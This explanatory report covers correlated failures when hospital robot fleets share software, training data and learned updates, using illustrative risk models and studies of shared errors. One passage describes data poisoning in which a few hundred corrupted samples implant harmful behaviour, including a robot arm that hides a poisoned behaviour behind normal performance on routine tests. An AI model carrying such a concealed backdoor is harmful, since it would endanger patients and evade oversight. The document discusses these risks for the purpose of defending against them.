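# Correlated failure risks when networked medical robots share learned updates across hospitals

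## How connected medical robots share data, software and learned behaviour

Medical robots are machines that move instruments, cameras or probes in or around a patient's body. In surgery, a surgeon nearly always controls the robot from a console, and its arms reproduce the surgeon's hand movements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, a professional society's account of a December 2026 workshop. Manufacturers increasingly connect these robots to networks to collect data and send out new software, and researchers are building robots that learn from one another's experience. A fleet is all the robots of one kind, across every hospital that uses them, that share software, a model or a manufacturer's service. Sharing lets every robot in a fleet benefit from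 experience at one hospital, but it can also spread a single mistake to all of them.

Take a hypothetical robot that helps surgeons to stitch tissue, in use at 40 hospitals. A learned model sets how hard the robot pulls on the thread. The maker retrains the model on recent operations and installs the new version everywhere, and on ordinary tissue the stitches hold more often than before. But few of those recent operations involved tissue that radiotherapy had left stiff and fragile, and on that tissue the new version pulls too hard. Suppose each hospital uses the robot for ten operations a week, and one operation in 50 involves irradiated tissue. If the update cuts the overall failure rate from 5% to 3%, failures across the fleet fall from 20 a week to 12. If it also raises the failure rate on irradiated tissue from 10% to 40%, failures there rise from about one a week to about three. Each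 hospital would see one only every three months or so, and might well put it down to a difficult patient. (These numbers are all illustrative.)

Engineers call such failures correlated, meaning that they occur together more often than they would if each robot failed independently. The new model is their common cause, the single shared fault, component or event that makes several robots fail. The maker changed the robot policy, which is the learned model that turns what a robot senses into movements. It did so through a learned update, a new version of a model that is trained on further data or experience and sent to robots already in use. The stitching example is hypothetical, projected from recorded incidents that mostly involve ordinary software or company networks.

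Robots become linked when a manufacturer sends them all the same software, when they learn from shared experience, or when they depend on a live connection while they work.

### Software updates from the maker

The simplest way robots at different hospitals are connected is through their manufacturer. A robot at one hospital logs a problem, or a surgeon there asks for a feature. The manufacturer's engineers change the software, obtain clearance where the regulator requires it, and release a new version, which robots at other hospitals then install. The first robot never communicates with the others, but a mistake in the new version can affect every robot that installs it.

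Hospitals already update some surgical robots remotely. In September 2025, Intuitive, which makes the da Vinci surgical robots, introduced Network CCM, a feature of the da Vinci 5 that lets hospital teams in the United States process software updates remotely (Intuitive, 2025). The first features delivered this way were Force Gauge, which shows the surgeon the force at the instrument's tip on a scale from 0 to 6.5 newtons, and In-Console Video Replay, which plays back earlier parts of the operation. The FDA cleared all three through its 510(k) process, in which a maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Stryker's Mako, which surgeons use for joint replacement, works without a network connection.

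Those first two features are not learned updates and don't change how the robot's arms move, but a display can still be a common cause of error. If a faulty release made the gauge read low, surgeons at every updated hospital would see the same misleading reading and might press harder than they meant to.

Intuitive's longer-term plans would bring learned models closer to the instruments. In July 2026, Intuitive (2026) described a framework of five layers, each building on the one before: good data, meaningful insights, guidance during operations, "augmented dexterity" and "supervised autonomy". Augmented dexterity means AI assistance with precision and control. Under supervised autonomy, AI would extend what a surgeon can do while the surgeon stays in control and accountable. The company says the work draws on a global dataset of more than 20 million da Vinci procedures. It calls supervised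 autonomy a longer-term vision, gives no date for it, and does not describe robots that retrain themselves. If Intuitive ships a model that moves instruments, a service like Network CCM would be an obvious way to deliver it, but the company has not announced any such plan.

### Learning from shared experience

Shared learning links robots more tightly, because events in one operating room change how robots elsewhere move. In the simplest form, hospitals send recordings to one place and a developer trains a model on all of them.

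The largest open collection of this sort is *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a research dataset of 780 hours of video matched with records of the robots' movements, from more than 50 institutions and 20 kinds of robot. The British maker CMR Surgical supplied 489 of those hours, all from procedures with its commercial Versius robot. The researchers trained GR00T-H on the data. GR00T-H is a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction in words and produces a robot's movements.

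Data from a Versius operation enters the pool, the model is trained on the pool, and the researchers then adapt it to a different robot with a little of that robot's own data. GR00T-H outperformed the same model without the surgical training on three platforms: the Versius, a research version of the da Vinci, and Virtual Incision's MIRA, for which the team used only 22 minutes of task data. Skill learned from one maker's robot had transferred to another's, and a flaw in the data could presumably transfer in the same way.

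GR00T-H is far from ready for use on patients. On a silicone practice pad it completed a whole suture in 5 of 20 attempts, while the three rival models completed none. On pork belly it averaged 64% across the 29 steps of a suture, but it succeeded at the two cutting steps only two and three times in ten. Nelson and colleagues have not tried it on live tissue, which bleeds and moves, and the model cannot detect a tear or a broken instrument. One result suggests that broad training data helps a model cope with changes in equipment. During the tests the instruments wore, and the team had to replace cameras with slightly different ones. An older type of policy, trained from scratch on one task, then fell below its published results, while GR00T-H still completed a quarter of its attempts.

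Privacy rules often make it hard for hospitals to send recordings elsewhere. Federated learning is a way round this: each hospital computes model changes on its own data and sends only those changes to be combined. The rule that combines them into one shared model is called aggregation. Hafeez, Mulkana and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, propose such a scheme for surgical robots, using a common rule called federated averaging:

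θ ← Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) θᵢ

Here θᵢ is the model after training at hospital i, nᵢ is the number of training samples at that hospital, and n is the total across all hospitals. A central server computes the weighted average θ and returns it to every hospital for the next round of training.

The averaging weights matter for the stitching robot. Suppose the hospital that treats most of the irradiated patients supplies 200 of 10,000 samples (again an illustrative figure). Its model then counts for 2% of the average. The other hospitals' data do little to steer training towards gentler stitching, and the specialist hospital gets back the same model as everyone else. The framework that Hafeez and colleagues propose, which is research and not a product, might help because its robots would choose among several policies according to the procedure and the patient's condition. They report surgical precision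 within 1.5% of what training on centralised data achieves, with 60% less leakage of private information than conventional methods.

No surgical robot on the market is known to pool learning across hospitals and update its own policy, though only a maker-by-maker check of the systems on sale could rule out an exception. Nelson and colleagues explain that surgical robots still work almost entirely at Level 1 of surgical autonomy, at which the robot assists and a human steers in real time, so most have no policy of their own to update. Regulation does allow more controlled learned updates. Moon Surgical's Maestro robot, for example, has a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA authorises in advance and which lets a maker change a device within stated limits without a new application.

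Such plans exist because regulators designed device approval for products that stay the same, while learning systems change after release. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical AI agents, treats the PCCP as the decisive US instrument for closing that gap. *ARC* (2026), a non-binding governance proposal for autonomous robots in general, would instead limit a robot's autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 5, according to how it learns. Robots whose models stay frozen, or change only through updates that pass a check, could reach level 4. Robots that learn on site could reach level 3. Robots that learn as a fleet would need more supervision and be held to level 2, at which a human supervises each task, unless every site checks updates for itself.

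### Live connections and telesurgery

In telesurgery, the surgeon operates a robot in another building, city or country. A network carries commands from the console to the robot and sends back images and sometimes force feedback. Routine robotic surgery does not need such a network. *A Review of Robotic Surgery* (Shaikh, Fitschen and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the largest systems, the da Vinci and Medtronic's Hugo, connect console and robot by cable within one operating room, and that long-distance use of the da Vinci remains experimental.

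Delay is the main technical hazard. Surgeons hardly notice a lag of up to 200 milliseconds, according to the studies that Shaikh and colleagues review. Performance declines beyond 300 milliseconds, and a lag of more than 600 is acceptable only for simple, low-risk surgery. Fibre-optic cable can keep the delay under 200 milliseconds over distances of up to 1,000 km. Keeping it low is harder over wireless links. In one trial on artificial tissue, over 300 km of 5G network, commands arrived after 18 milliseconds but video took 350, and the surgeon judged the set-up inadequate for real operations.

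Surgeons have begun operating on patients remotely as part of research. In October 2026 the Florida surgeon Vipul Patel removed the prostate of a 66-year-old man in a hospital 35 miles away, with a second qualified surgeon in the room with the patient. ABC News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics* (2026) reports that this was the first such operation between two US hospitals and part of an FDA-authorised study. Surgeons in the same study had already performed nearly a dozen operations between Orlando and Luanda, Angola, which are more than 7,000 miles apart. Endovascular Today's *XCath Iris Endovascular Surgical Robotic System Used in First Telerobotic Stroke Procedure* (2026) reports that, in Panama, a neurosurgeon used a robot to treat a stroke patient more than 120 miles away, and that the robot is not yet cleared for sale in any country.

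Companies are preparing for wider use of telesurgery, Kelly (2026) reports in *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?* The manufacturer SS Innovations told MedTech Dive that it will push for telesurgery in the US and Europe once regulators there clear its robot. In July 2026, Intuitive presented a plan for surgeons in California and Georgia to share control of a da Vinci 5 working on a tissue model, using software that the company is still developing and cannot sell. US regulation is unsettled. The FDA issued draft guidance for surgical robots in September 2026, according to Kelly (2026) in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, and held a two-day workshop in December to gather views from manufacturers, clinicians and patients. The workshop's subject was robots that act autonomously or under remote control, according to the FDA's notice, *Evaluating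 Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026).

When a telesurgery link joins one console to one robot, a surgeon's slip harms one patient. Failures become correlated when many operations rely on the same network or service, even if no learned model is involved. In a hypothetical case, if the delay on a shared network jumped from 150 to 700 milliseconds, every operation running over it would exceed the delay limit at the same moment.

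### A fleet of 96 robots with one policy

The clearest demonstration of learning across a fleet comes from outside medicine. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) describes up to 96 two-armed robots of a single model working on five tasks: arranging flowers, folding T-shirts, charging a phone, assembling a stool, and packing a phone and its accessories into a box. The robots working on a task shared one policy. They were connected in all three ways at once, because they pooled their recordings, worked from successive versions of the policy, and received movement commands over a live connection from the cloud servers that ran the policy.

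The learning loop starts with a policy that human experts have trained by demonstration and correction. The robots then attempt the task on their own. An operator labels each attempt a success or a failure and resets the scene, and the recording goes to the training servers. Training imitates only successful attempts, but the system uses failures to choose which parts of them to emphasize. It takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before a failure, searches the fleet's successes for similar moments, and trains more often on what the successful robots did there. When one robot fumbles a charger, for example, the policy can learn to copy what a robot elsewhere in the hall did right. The fleet then receives the updated policy and gathers new experience with it.

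With 96 robots, the success rate for packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The researchers measured this over 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data, so the gain did not come only from familiarity with particular machines. The average across all five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. With the same collection time per robot, a fleet of 16 reached only 86.7% on phone packing.

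Sharing helps because a situation that one robot meets too rarely to learn from comes up often enough across a large fleet, and the remedy then reaches robots that have never met it. Pooling could be both how the stitching robot's error on irradiated tissue spread and the quickest way to correct it. However, applying the phone results to patients is an analogy. The two test robots were the same model as the others and did the same tasks, and tissue varies far more than phone boxes do.

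The study also found that a shared learned update can make a fleet worse. After training with only eight robots, the policies for stool assembly and phone packing did worse than the ones they had started from. The researchers suggest that small fleets may not collect enough varied successes to match the failures. With 16 robots, phone packing fell from 79.2% to 64.2% when the researchers turned off the search for similar moments, and to 57.5% when they instead trimmed the actions just before and after each matched moment. The researchers were comparing settings and could discard the bad results, but a maker that installed such a policy across a fleet would have lowered performance everywhere.

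Faults in individual robots caused little disruption. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports 30 faults on 22 of 96 robots during a one-day run, including network interruptions, exhausted memory, and battery and joint problems. The control system restarted the affected robot's software while the others carried on, and faults took up 1.3% of total robot time. The paper calls this fault tolerance, but it does not correct an error in the shared policy. A robot with a bad policy makes the wrong movement while its software and connection work normally, and a restart only reconnects it to the same policy.

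Other measures are needed to contain that kind of error. In a staged release, the maker sends an update to a small group first and widens the group only when the results meet set conditions. Rollback returns a robot to an earlier version known to work. Isolation uses technical limits to stop a fault or intruder in one system from reaching another. Each robot also needs a safe state, such as holding still with its brakes on, which it enters after a fault to minimize harm to the patient. Stopping is riskier for a surgical robot, which may have a needle halfway through a blood vessel, than for a robot that packs phones, which can stop anywhere and wait for an operator.

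## Mapping shared parts and estimating the size of a correlated failure

Staged release, isolation and rollback contain a shared fault only if someone knows which robots share the faulty part. Reliability engineers have studied shared faults in nuclear plants and other industries since the 1970s. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, distinguishes the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, a property that exposes several items to the same cause. For the stitching robot, the root cause was the shortage of irradiated tissue in the training data, and the coupling factor was that all 40 hospitals ran the same model. A maker can list the coupling factors in advance because they depend on how it builds and runs its robots, even though it can't foresee every root cause.

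### Listing what the robots share

A practical way to list the shared parts is to start with one robot and note what it needs to run, what can change its behaviour, and what should catch its mistakes. Some links between robots don't involve software. *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1989) sorts links into functional, spatial and human couplings. Robots that rely on one cloud server have a functional coupling, robots in the same flooded basement have a spatial one, and robots that the same technician misadjusted have a human one.

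US regulators already ask for some of this. In cybersecurity guidance from February, the FDA (2026) defines a "medical device system" to include hospital networks, other devices and software update servers, and it recommends that makers assess each device's risks within that larger system. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the FDA also recommends that makers submit a "multi-patient harm" view and a software bill of materials, which lists the software components inside a device. RAPS quotes the FDA's example of multi-patient harm, in which all the bedside monitors on a network restart at once and the hospital has too few staff to watch every patient in person.

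Components from outside suppliers need particular care because unrelated manufacturers may use the same one. The FDA cites two sets of security flaws in widely used networking components, URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, which raised safety concerns across many kinds of medical devices.

The table below is an inventory for a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 robots at 400 hospitals. All the counts are illustrative.

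| Shared part | How it could fail | Robots that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot policy | An update handles a rare kind of tissue badly | 800 on the current version |
| Training data | The recordings lack a group of patients or carry wrong labels | 1,000, including those on older versions |
| Operating system | A flaw crashes the robot or lets an intruder in | 1,000 |
| Update server | It sends out a wrong or corrupted file | 900 that update over the network |
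| Signing key | A thief uses it to make malicious software look genuine | 1,000 |
| Cloud service | An outage or delay interrupts a function during surgery | 300 that use it live |
| Administrator accounts | An intruder with a stolen password changes settings | 900 for the maker's account, 3 for one hospital's |
| Service tools | A badly calibrated tool misadjusts each robot it touches | 40 on one technician's round |
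| Safety checks | A force limit that is too high lets dangerous movements through | 1,000 |

The counts differ from row to row, so no single fleet size works for every calculation. The maker uses a signing key, a secret code, to mark its software as genuine. Robots accept any update with that mark, so even the 100 robots that technicians update by hand depend on the key, though they never contact the update server. Rolling back a faulty policy may not remove the effects of bad training data, because the earlier version that the maker restores on 800 robots may have learned from the same incomplete recordings. Some parts also give access to others. If the maker's administrator account controls the update server, one stolen password endangers every robot the server reaches.

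Safety checks are on the list because they can share a weakness with the system they check. If developers set the force limit from the same recordings used to train the policy, the limit could be wrong for the same irradiated tissue on which the policy pulls too hard.

The evidence behind these rows is uneven. Ordinary software has failed in several of these ways. For example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world in 2024. The entries for the robot policy and its training data are projections.

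### Why the average failure rate hides the danger

Suppose that each of the 1,000 robots has a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day. (This and the other failure rates here are illustrative.) The expected number of failures is one a day, whatever the robots share. If they fail independently, about 37% of days have no failures, another 37% have exactly one, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in ten million. If the failures are fully shared, no robot fails on 999 days out of 1,000, on average, and every robot fails on the remaining day, so the chance of ten or more failures on a given day is one in a thousand.

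The fleet with fully shared failures also looks safer for most of its time in service. It has a 48% chance of running for two years without a failure, whereas a fleet of independent robots with the same failure rate would almost certainly have at least one. Two years without a failure is therefore weak evidence that a fleet is safe from a shared fault.

Real fleets fall somewhere in between. Pairwise correlation, r, measures how closely the failures of any two robots go together. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two robots always fail on the same days. For n robots that each fail with probability p, the variance of the number of failures, X, is:

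Var(X) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent robots. Inside the brackets, each of a robot's n − 1 partners adds r. With 999 partners, even a correlation of 0.01 brings the bracketed term to 10.99. The variance then rises from about 1 to about 11, and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) rises from about 1 to 3.3.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for how often two AI models make the same mistake. For two robots with the same failure rate p, the probability that both fail is p² + rp(1 − p). With r = 0.01, a given pair of robots fails together on about 11 days in a million, against one in a million if their failures are independent. Once one robot has failed, the maker should expect about 11 others to fail that day, compared with one if failures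 were independent.

Even so, r alone doesn't determine how bad the worst day will be. A correlation of about 0.01 could come from a fault that stops the whole fleet on one day in 100,000, or roughly once in 270 years. It could also come from a fault that occurs on one day in 1,000 and gives each robot a 10% chance of failing, so that about 100 fail together roughly every three years. The mean and variance of the number of daily failures are almost the same in both cases, but the chance of ten or more failures on a given day is about one in 100,000 in the first case and about one in 1,000 in the second.

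### The beta-factor model and the value of a spare robot

Engineers often use a simpler model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. The beta-factor model splits the failure rate of a component, λ, into an independent part and a shared part:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

Here β is the fraction of failures that come from a common cause. Suppose a hospital keeps a second, identical robot as a spare, and a tenth of failures are shared. The chance that both robots fail on a given day is roughly:

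βp + [(1 − β)p]² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081

The chance that both robots fail on the same day is about one in 10,000, compared with about one in a million if they failed independently. When the main robot fails, the spare has about a one in ten chance of being out of action too, where the hospital might have assumed one in a thousand. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared part, so making each robot mechanically more reliable would hardly reduce it. Manual instruments are a better backup for a software fault because they don't run the software.

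Engineers usually choose β by judgement or with a checklist. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a 37-question checklist from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It gives a β between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the devices that act on their signals. They object that its scores look somewhat arbitrary and are unexplained. An older checklist that Humphreys proposed in 1987 gives a β between 0.1% and 30%. Both checklists date from before surgical robots had learned policies, so they apply to learned updates only by analogy.

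For a fault in a learned policy, β could be close to 1, since identical policies will tend to mishandle the same tissue. If 90% of a robot's failures are mechanical, with a β of 2%, and the other 10% come from its policy, with a β of 90%, the overall β is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.9, or about 11%. In this example, the policy causes more than four-fifths of the shared failures.

The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause makes every component fail, a limitation that matters more for fleets than for pairs. Rausand and Lundteigen also describe the binomial failure rate model, in which shocks arrive at random and each component has some chance of surviving each shock. In one of their examples, three safety channels back each other up, and each shock has a 20% chance of disabling each channel. Fewer than one shock in 100 disables all three, yet shocks account for about 94% of the system's probability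 of failing when needed.

The binomial model is difficult to use because engineers have to count every shock, including the ones that did no damage. This should be easier than usual for learned updates, because each update is a potential shock and the maker knows how many it has released. The maker is less likely to know how many robots a bad update would affect, because that depends on which patients each hospital treats.

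### Estimating harm from a faulty update

A robot that stops is easy to notice. A learned update may instead leave every robot running and make each operation slightly more dangerous, so the number of operations matters more than the number of robots that fail. A rough estimate of the harm is:

expected added events = robots × operations per day × days until stopped × added risk per operation

If a faulty update reaches 1,000 robots that each perform two operations a day, and the maker takes five days to stop it, the robots will perform 10,000 operations with the fault. If the fault causes one additional serious event per 2,000 operations, the expected harm is five additional serious events. Stopping the update after one day would reduce that number to one, and limiting the update to 100 robots for the full five days would reduce it to 0.5.

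These numbers are illustrative, but fleets of this size exist. Intuitive (2026) reported 11,710 da Vinci systems installed at the end of June. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuitive Surgical Q3 2026* (2026) reports that surgeons performed more than 10,000 procedures a day on the company's systems in the following quarter. That is less than one per system per day, so a robot doing two a day is busy, but the daily total is still five times that of the illustrative fleet. The systems span several models, so a single update would probably not reach them all.

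If the update is faulty, the expected harm is five events, but the maker doesn't know before release whether it is faulty. If one update in 50 has a fault like this, the expected harm is a tenth of an event per update, which may look acceptable beside the update's benefits. As with the daily failure rate, the average doesn't match any actual outcome, because 49 of the 50 updates cause no added events and one causes about five.

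The formula can also mislead when an update helps most patients but harms a few. At the failure rates in the stitching example, the added risk per operation is negative, and this fleet would have about 200 fewer failed stitches over five days. But it would have about 60 more failures among the 200 operations on irradiated tissue. A maker that applied the formula only to the average patient would miss these extra failures, so it should repeat the calculation for each patient group that the update might affect differently.

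### Whether separately built systems fail independently

If identical robots make poor backups for each other, a hospital could keep a backup robot from a different maker, and a maker could have a separate team build its safety checks. How much these measures help depends on whether people who work separately make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students didn't discuss the work with one another, and every program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. On a million further tests, 23 of the programs succeeded more than 99.9% of the time, and six never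 failed. But two or more programs failed on the same test in 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its results. Programs may share faults because some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working alone make mistakes in the same places.

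Supporters of the multi-version approach criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. In the original paper, they limited their conclusion to one small program and did not claim that using several versions never helps.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the agents had made the same geometrical mistake, even though they used different models and programming languages. A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make, but it can remove mistakes peculiar to one program. Voting among three programs reduced the average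 number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. The worst trio failed 419 tests, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar partial benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve language models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Their failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of what the problem allowed. If the same holds for robots, a second system would help least with unusual patients, who are most likely to need it.

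Language models from different companies also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

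People's errors may be more varied than those of AI systems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading language models, and cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This is some reason to prefer a surgeon who can finish the operation by hand over a second AI system, though forecasting is very different from surgery.

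Choosing a different kind of system is not enough to prevent shared errors if that system is less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge whether claims were true, and read the answers from the models' internal activity. With one method of reading them, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another method, the share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

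Suppose a robot has two safety checks that each miss 10% of dangerous movements (an illustrative rate). If the checks were independent, both would miss only 1% of these movements. By the same formula, at a correlation of 0.36, both miss about 4.2%. Replacing one check with a less similar one that lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to about 3.3%. If the replacement misses 15% of dangerous movements, however, both checks miss about 4.3%, so the maker gains nothing.

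None of these experiments involved robots, so applying them to surgery is an analogy. If makers train on the same public data, that is a more direct reason to expect their learned policies to overlap. In the Open-H-Embodiment collection, for example, most of the hours come from one company's robot. Two different brands' policies trained on this collection could share an entry in the inventory's training-data row.

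### Why correlation is hard to estimate for medical robots

Knight and Leveson could measure correlation because they gave every program the same million inputs. Surgeons can't repeat an operation on the same patient with a different robot. They can compare failures across hospitals, but hospitals that treat difficult patients will have more failures whether or not their robots share a fault. Some of the correlation in such records would come from the patients, and a maker that ignored this might blame its software for that correlation.

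Shared failures are also too rare to measure in a reasonable time. In the earlier example of a fleet in which about 100 robots fail together on one day in 1,000, 69% of years have no such day. After such a year, the maker would conclude from its records that the correlation was close to zero. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the very low failure rates such software requires, no experiment could establish that separately written versions fail independently.

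The nuclear industry has collected data on common-cause failures for decades, but a study for the NRC still describes the data as extremely sparse. Its researchers had to compare estimation methods on simulated failures because there were too few real ones to show which method worked best. Makers of medical robots face the same shortage. Each learned update also changes the part that the robots share, so years of good results with earlier versions may be weak evidence of how the next one will perform.

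A maker that doesn't know the correlation can still plan by taking the number of robots that share each part from the inventory, assuming that all of them are affected, and putting that number into the exposure formula. For the 900 robots on the update server, five days at two operations a day comes to 9,000 operations. This method will overstate the harm from a fault that affects only some robots or patients, but it doesn't require an estimate of how often rare failures coincide. The maker can also reduce the exposure by limiting how many robots receive an update at once and by stopping a bad update sooner.

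## Checking hospital experience before it enters the shared model

A maker can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to fewer robots, and it can also try to keep bad experience out of the update. Experience passes through five steps between an operation and the shared model. The robot records the operation, someone labels the recording, the hospital trains the model on it, a server combines the changes from all the hospitals, and the maker accepts or rejects the result. Honest mistakes, local habits and deliberately corrupted contributions can enter at every step, and they often look alike to whoever checks them later.

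Surgical robots on the market don't appear to learn from updates shared across hospitals, so the evidence comes from studies of other robots and of diagnostic models. The robot studies examine learned updates directly, but in robots that stack cubes or steer around obstacles. The diagnostic studies use real hospital data but no robots, so their findings apply only by analogy.

### Recording the operation

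Two robots of the same model can produce very different records of similar work. In *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning...*, Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected demonstrations on the same type of low-cost arm at three sites. The wrist rotations recorded at two of the sites were 101.8° apart and did not overlap. The researchers attribute such differences to each arm's calibration and each operator's habits.

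A much smaller error could affect the stitching robot. If one hospital's force sensor reads 10% low, for example, a pull of 2 newtons is recorded as 1.8, and robots with accurate sensors will pull too gently if their model learns from that record. Surgeons' habits can also distort the record. If surgeons at one hospital turn off the robot's assistance whenever a case becomes difficult, and this also stops the recording, that hospital's patients will look easier to treat than they are.

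Staff with routine access to data collection could deliberately corrupt the data at this step without a break-in, according to *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), a review of 41 security studies. In the laboratory experiments it cites, 100 to 500 corrupted samples were enough to implant harmful behaviour. The absolute number mattered more than the share of the dataset, so a larger dataset gives less protection than a maker might expect. The experiments mostly concerned image and language models, and the review's hospital scenarios are hypothetical. There is also some evidence from robots. In *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026), a robot arm trained on a few corrupted recordings still performed normally under ordinary instructions, so a routine test would have missed the problem.

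### Labelling what happened

An operator could immediately label each attempt by the 96 phone-packing robots a success or a failure, but a surgical stitch may hold in the operating room and fail a week later. Hospitals may also apply the same label to different things. *Streaming artificial intelligence for cross-centre analysis of robotic prostatectomy workflows* (2026) used one protocol to define the phases of prostate operations at three centres. The surgeons' techniques still differed, and the researchers did not measure how often the video labellers agreed. Because the training data and parts of the models also differed, the researchers could not establish why performance varied between centres.

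The most valuable label may be a correction, in which a surgeon takes over from the robot or tells it to do something else. Its meaning can be hard to recover afterwards. In their October 2026 position paper, *When Human Corrections Travel*, Subbaraju, Zaland and Bhuyan point out that "move left" could be meant to avoid someone's hand, clear an obstacle or follow a local preference.

The main example has three robots that fit panels alongside people. A person physically guides robot A away from someone's hand. Robot B completes many easy insertions and receives only reports of success. Robot C has a different gripper and works at a different height, and someone asks it to slow down. That request could reflect either a preference or a necessary limit on contact. A model that combines all three robots' experience might insert panels more successfully on average but avoid hands less reliably.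 It might also pass C's timing to a robot for which it is unsafe.

Subbaraju and colleagues want each correction to carry its context: how the person gave it, what the task was, who was nearby, what change the person intended, how certain that interpretation is, and where others may use it. A site that can't supply this context should not share the correction. They also want each receiving site to test an update before using it. If a stitching robot's record shows only that a surgeon loosened the thread, the model could learn to pull less hard on every patient, which would leave ordinary stitches slack. Adding that the surgeon did so because radiotherapy had made the tissue fragile would support a narrower lesson about fragile tissue.

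The paper offers "counterexamples and a falsifiable evaluation agenda, not experimental results". It states that the case for its restrictions would weaken if ordinary averaging kept the same rare protective behaviour on every robot, with similar privacy and human effort. A gate that rejected almost every update wouldn't support the proposal either, since the robots would then learn almost nothing from one another.

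### Training at each hospital

Good recordings and labels don't help if the robot learning from them is broken. *Beyond Easy Clients* (Tun, Thwal and colleagues, 2026) simulated eight wheeled robots that learned by trial and error to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. When all eight worked properly, a shared policy built by plain averaging succeeded in 68.7% of trials. Success fell to 55.0% when one robot moved at random during training, as if its motor had failed.

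One remedy is to give more weight to the robots with the highest scores, but this can favour robots with easy work. When no robot was defective, this method achieved only 57.9%, because robots in empty rooms scored well but had nothing left to learn. Hospitals that treat straightforward cases could dominate a surgical model in the same way.

Tun and colleagues instead had each robot test the shared policy before and after its local training. The server gave more weight to robots whose training had improved the policy, especially if the policy had performed badly beforehand. This method succeeded in 75.5% of trials without the defective robot and 75.6% with it. The team ran each experiment three times and tried only one kind of defect. The robots also reported their own scores, so a dishonest hospital could claim a false improvement. Each test took 200 attempts, which a hospital would have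 to run on a simulator or practice tissue.

### Averaging honest contributions

After local training, the server combines the changes. Federated averaging, which the stitching example used earlier for whole models, can also be written in terms of changes:

Δ = Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) Δᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the change that hospital i made to the model. Each change is weighted, as before, by nᵢ / n, the hospital's share of the training samples. The server adds Δ to the old shared model.

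How well federated training works with honest hospitals depends heavily on how much they differ. Duan and colleagues compared it with training on pooled data in a simulation that divided 40 tasks among eight sites, all with the same robot. Their most successful model, which had already learned from more than 10,000 hours of robot data, succeeded in 97.5% of trials after federated training and 97.0% after pooled training. A smaller model with only about 100 hours of earlier training fell from 90.0% after pooled training to 75.25% after federated training. They explain the drop by saying that a weakly trained model has to change a lot at each site, and the average of several very different models works poorly.

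On physical arms, even the stronger model did worse with federated training. With two sites, it stacked cubes in 55.0% of trials after federated training and 70.8% after pooled training. In a separate experiment with three sites, the rates were 43.3% and 67.8%. The federated policy typically reached for the right cube but couldn't grip it firmly or place it precisely. The researchers think differences between the sites, especially in calibration, are the likely cause. In simulation, they tried two aggregation methods designed for sites that differ, and neither did better than plain averaging.

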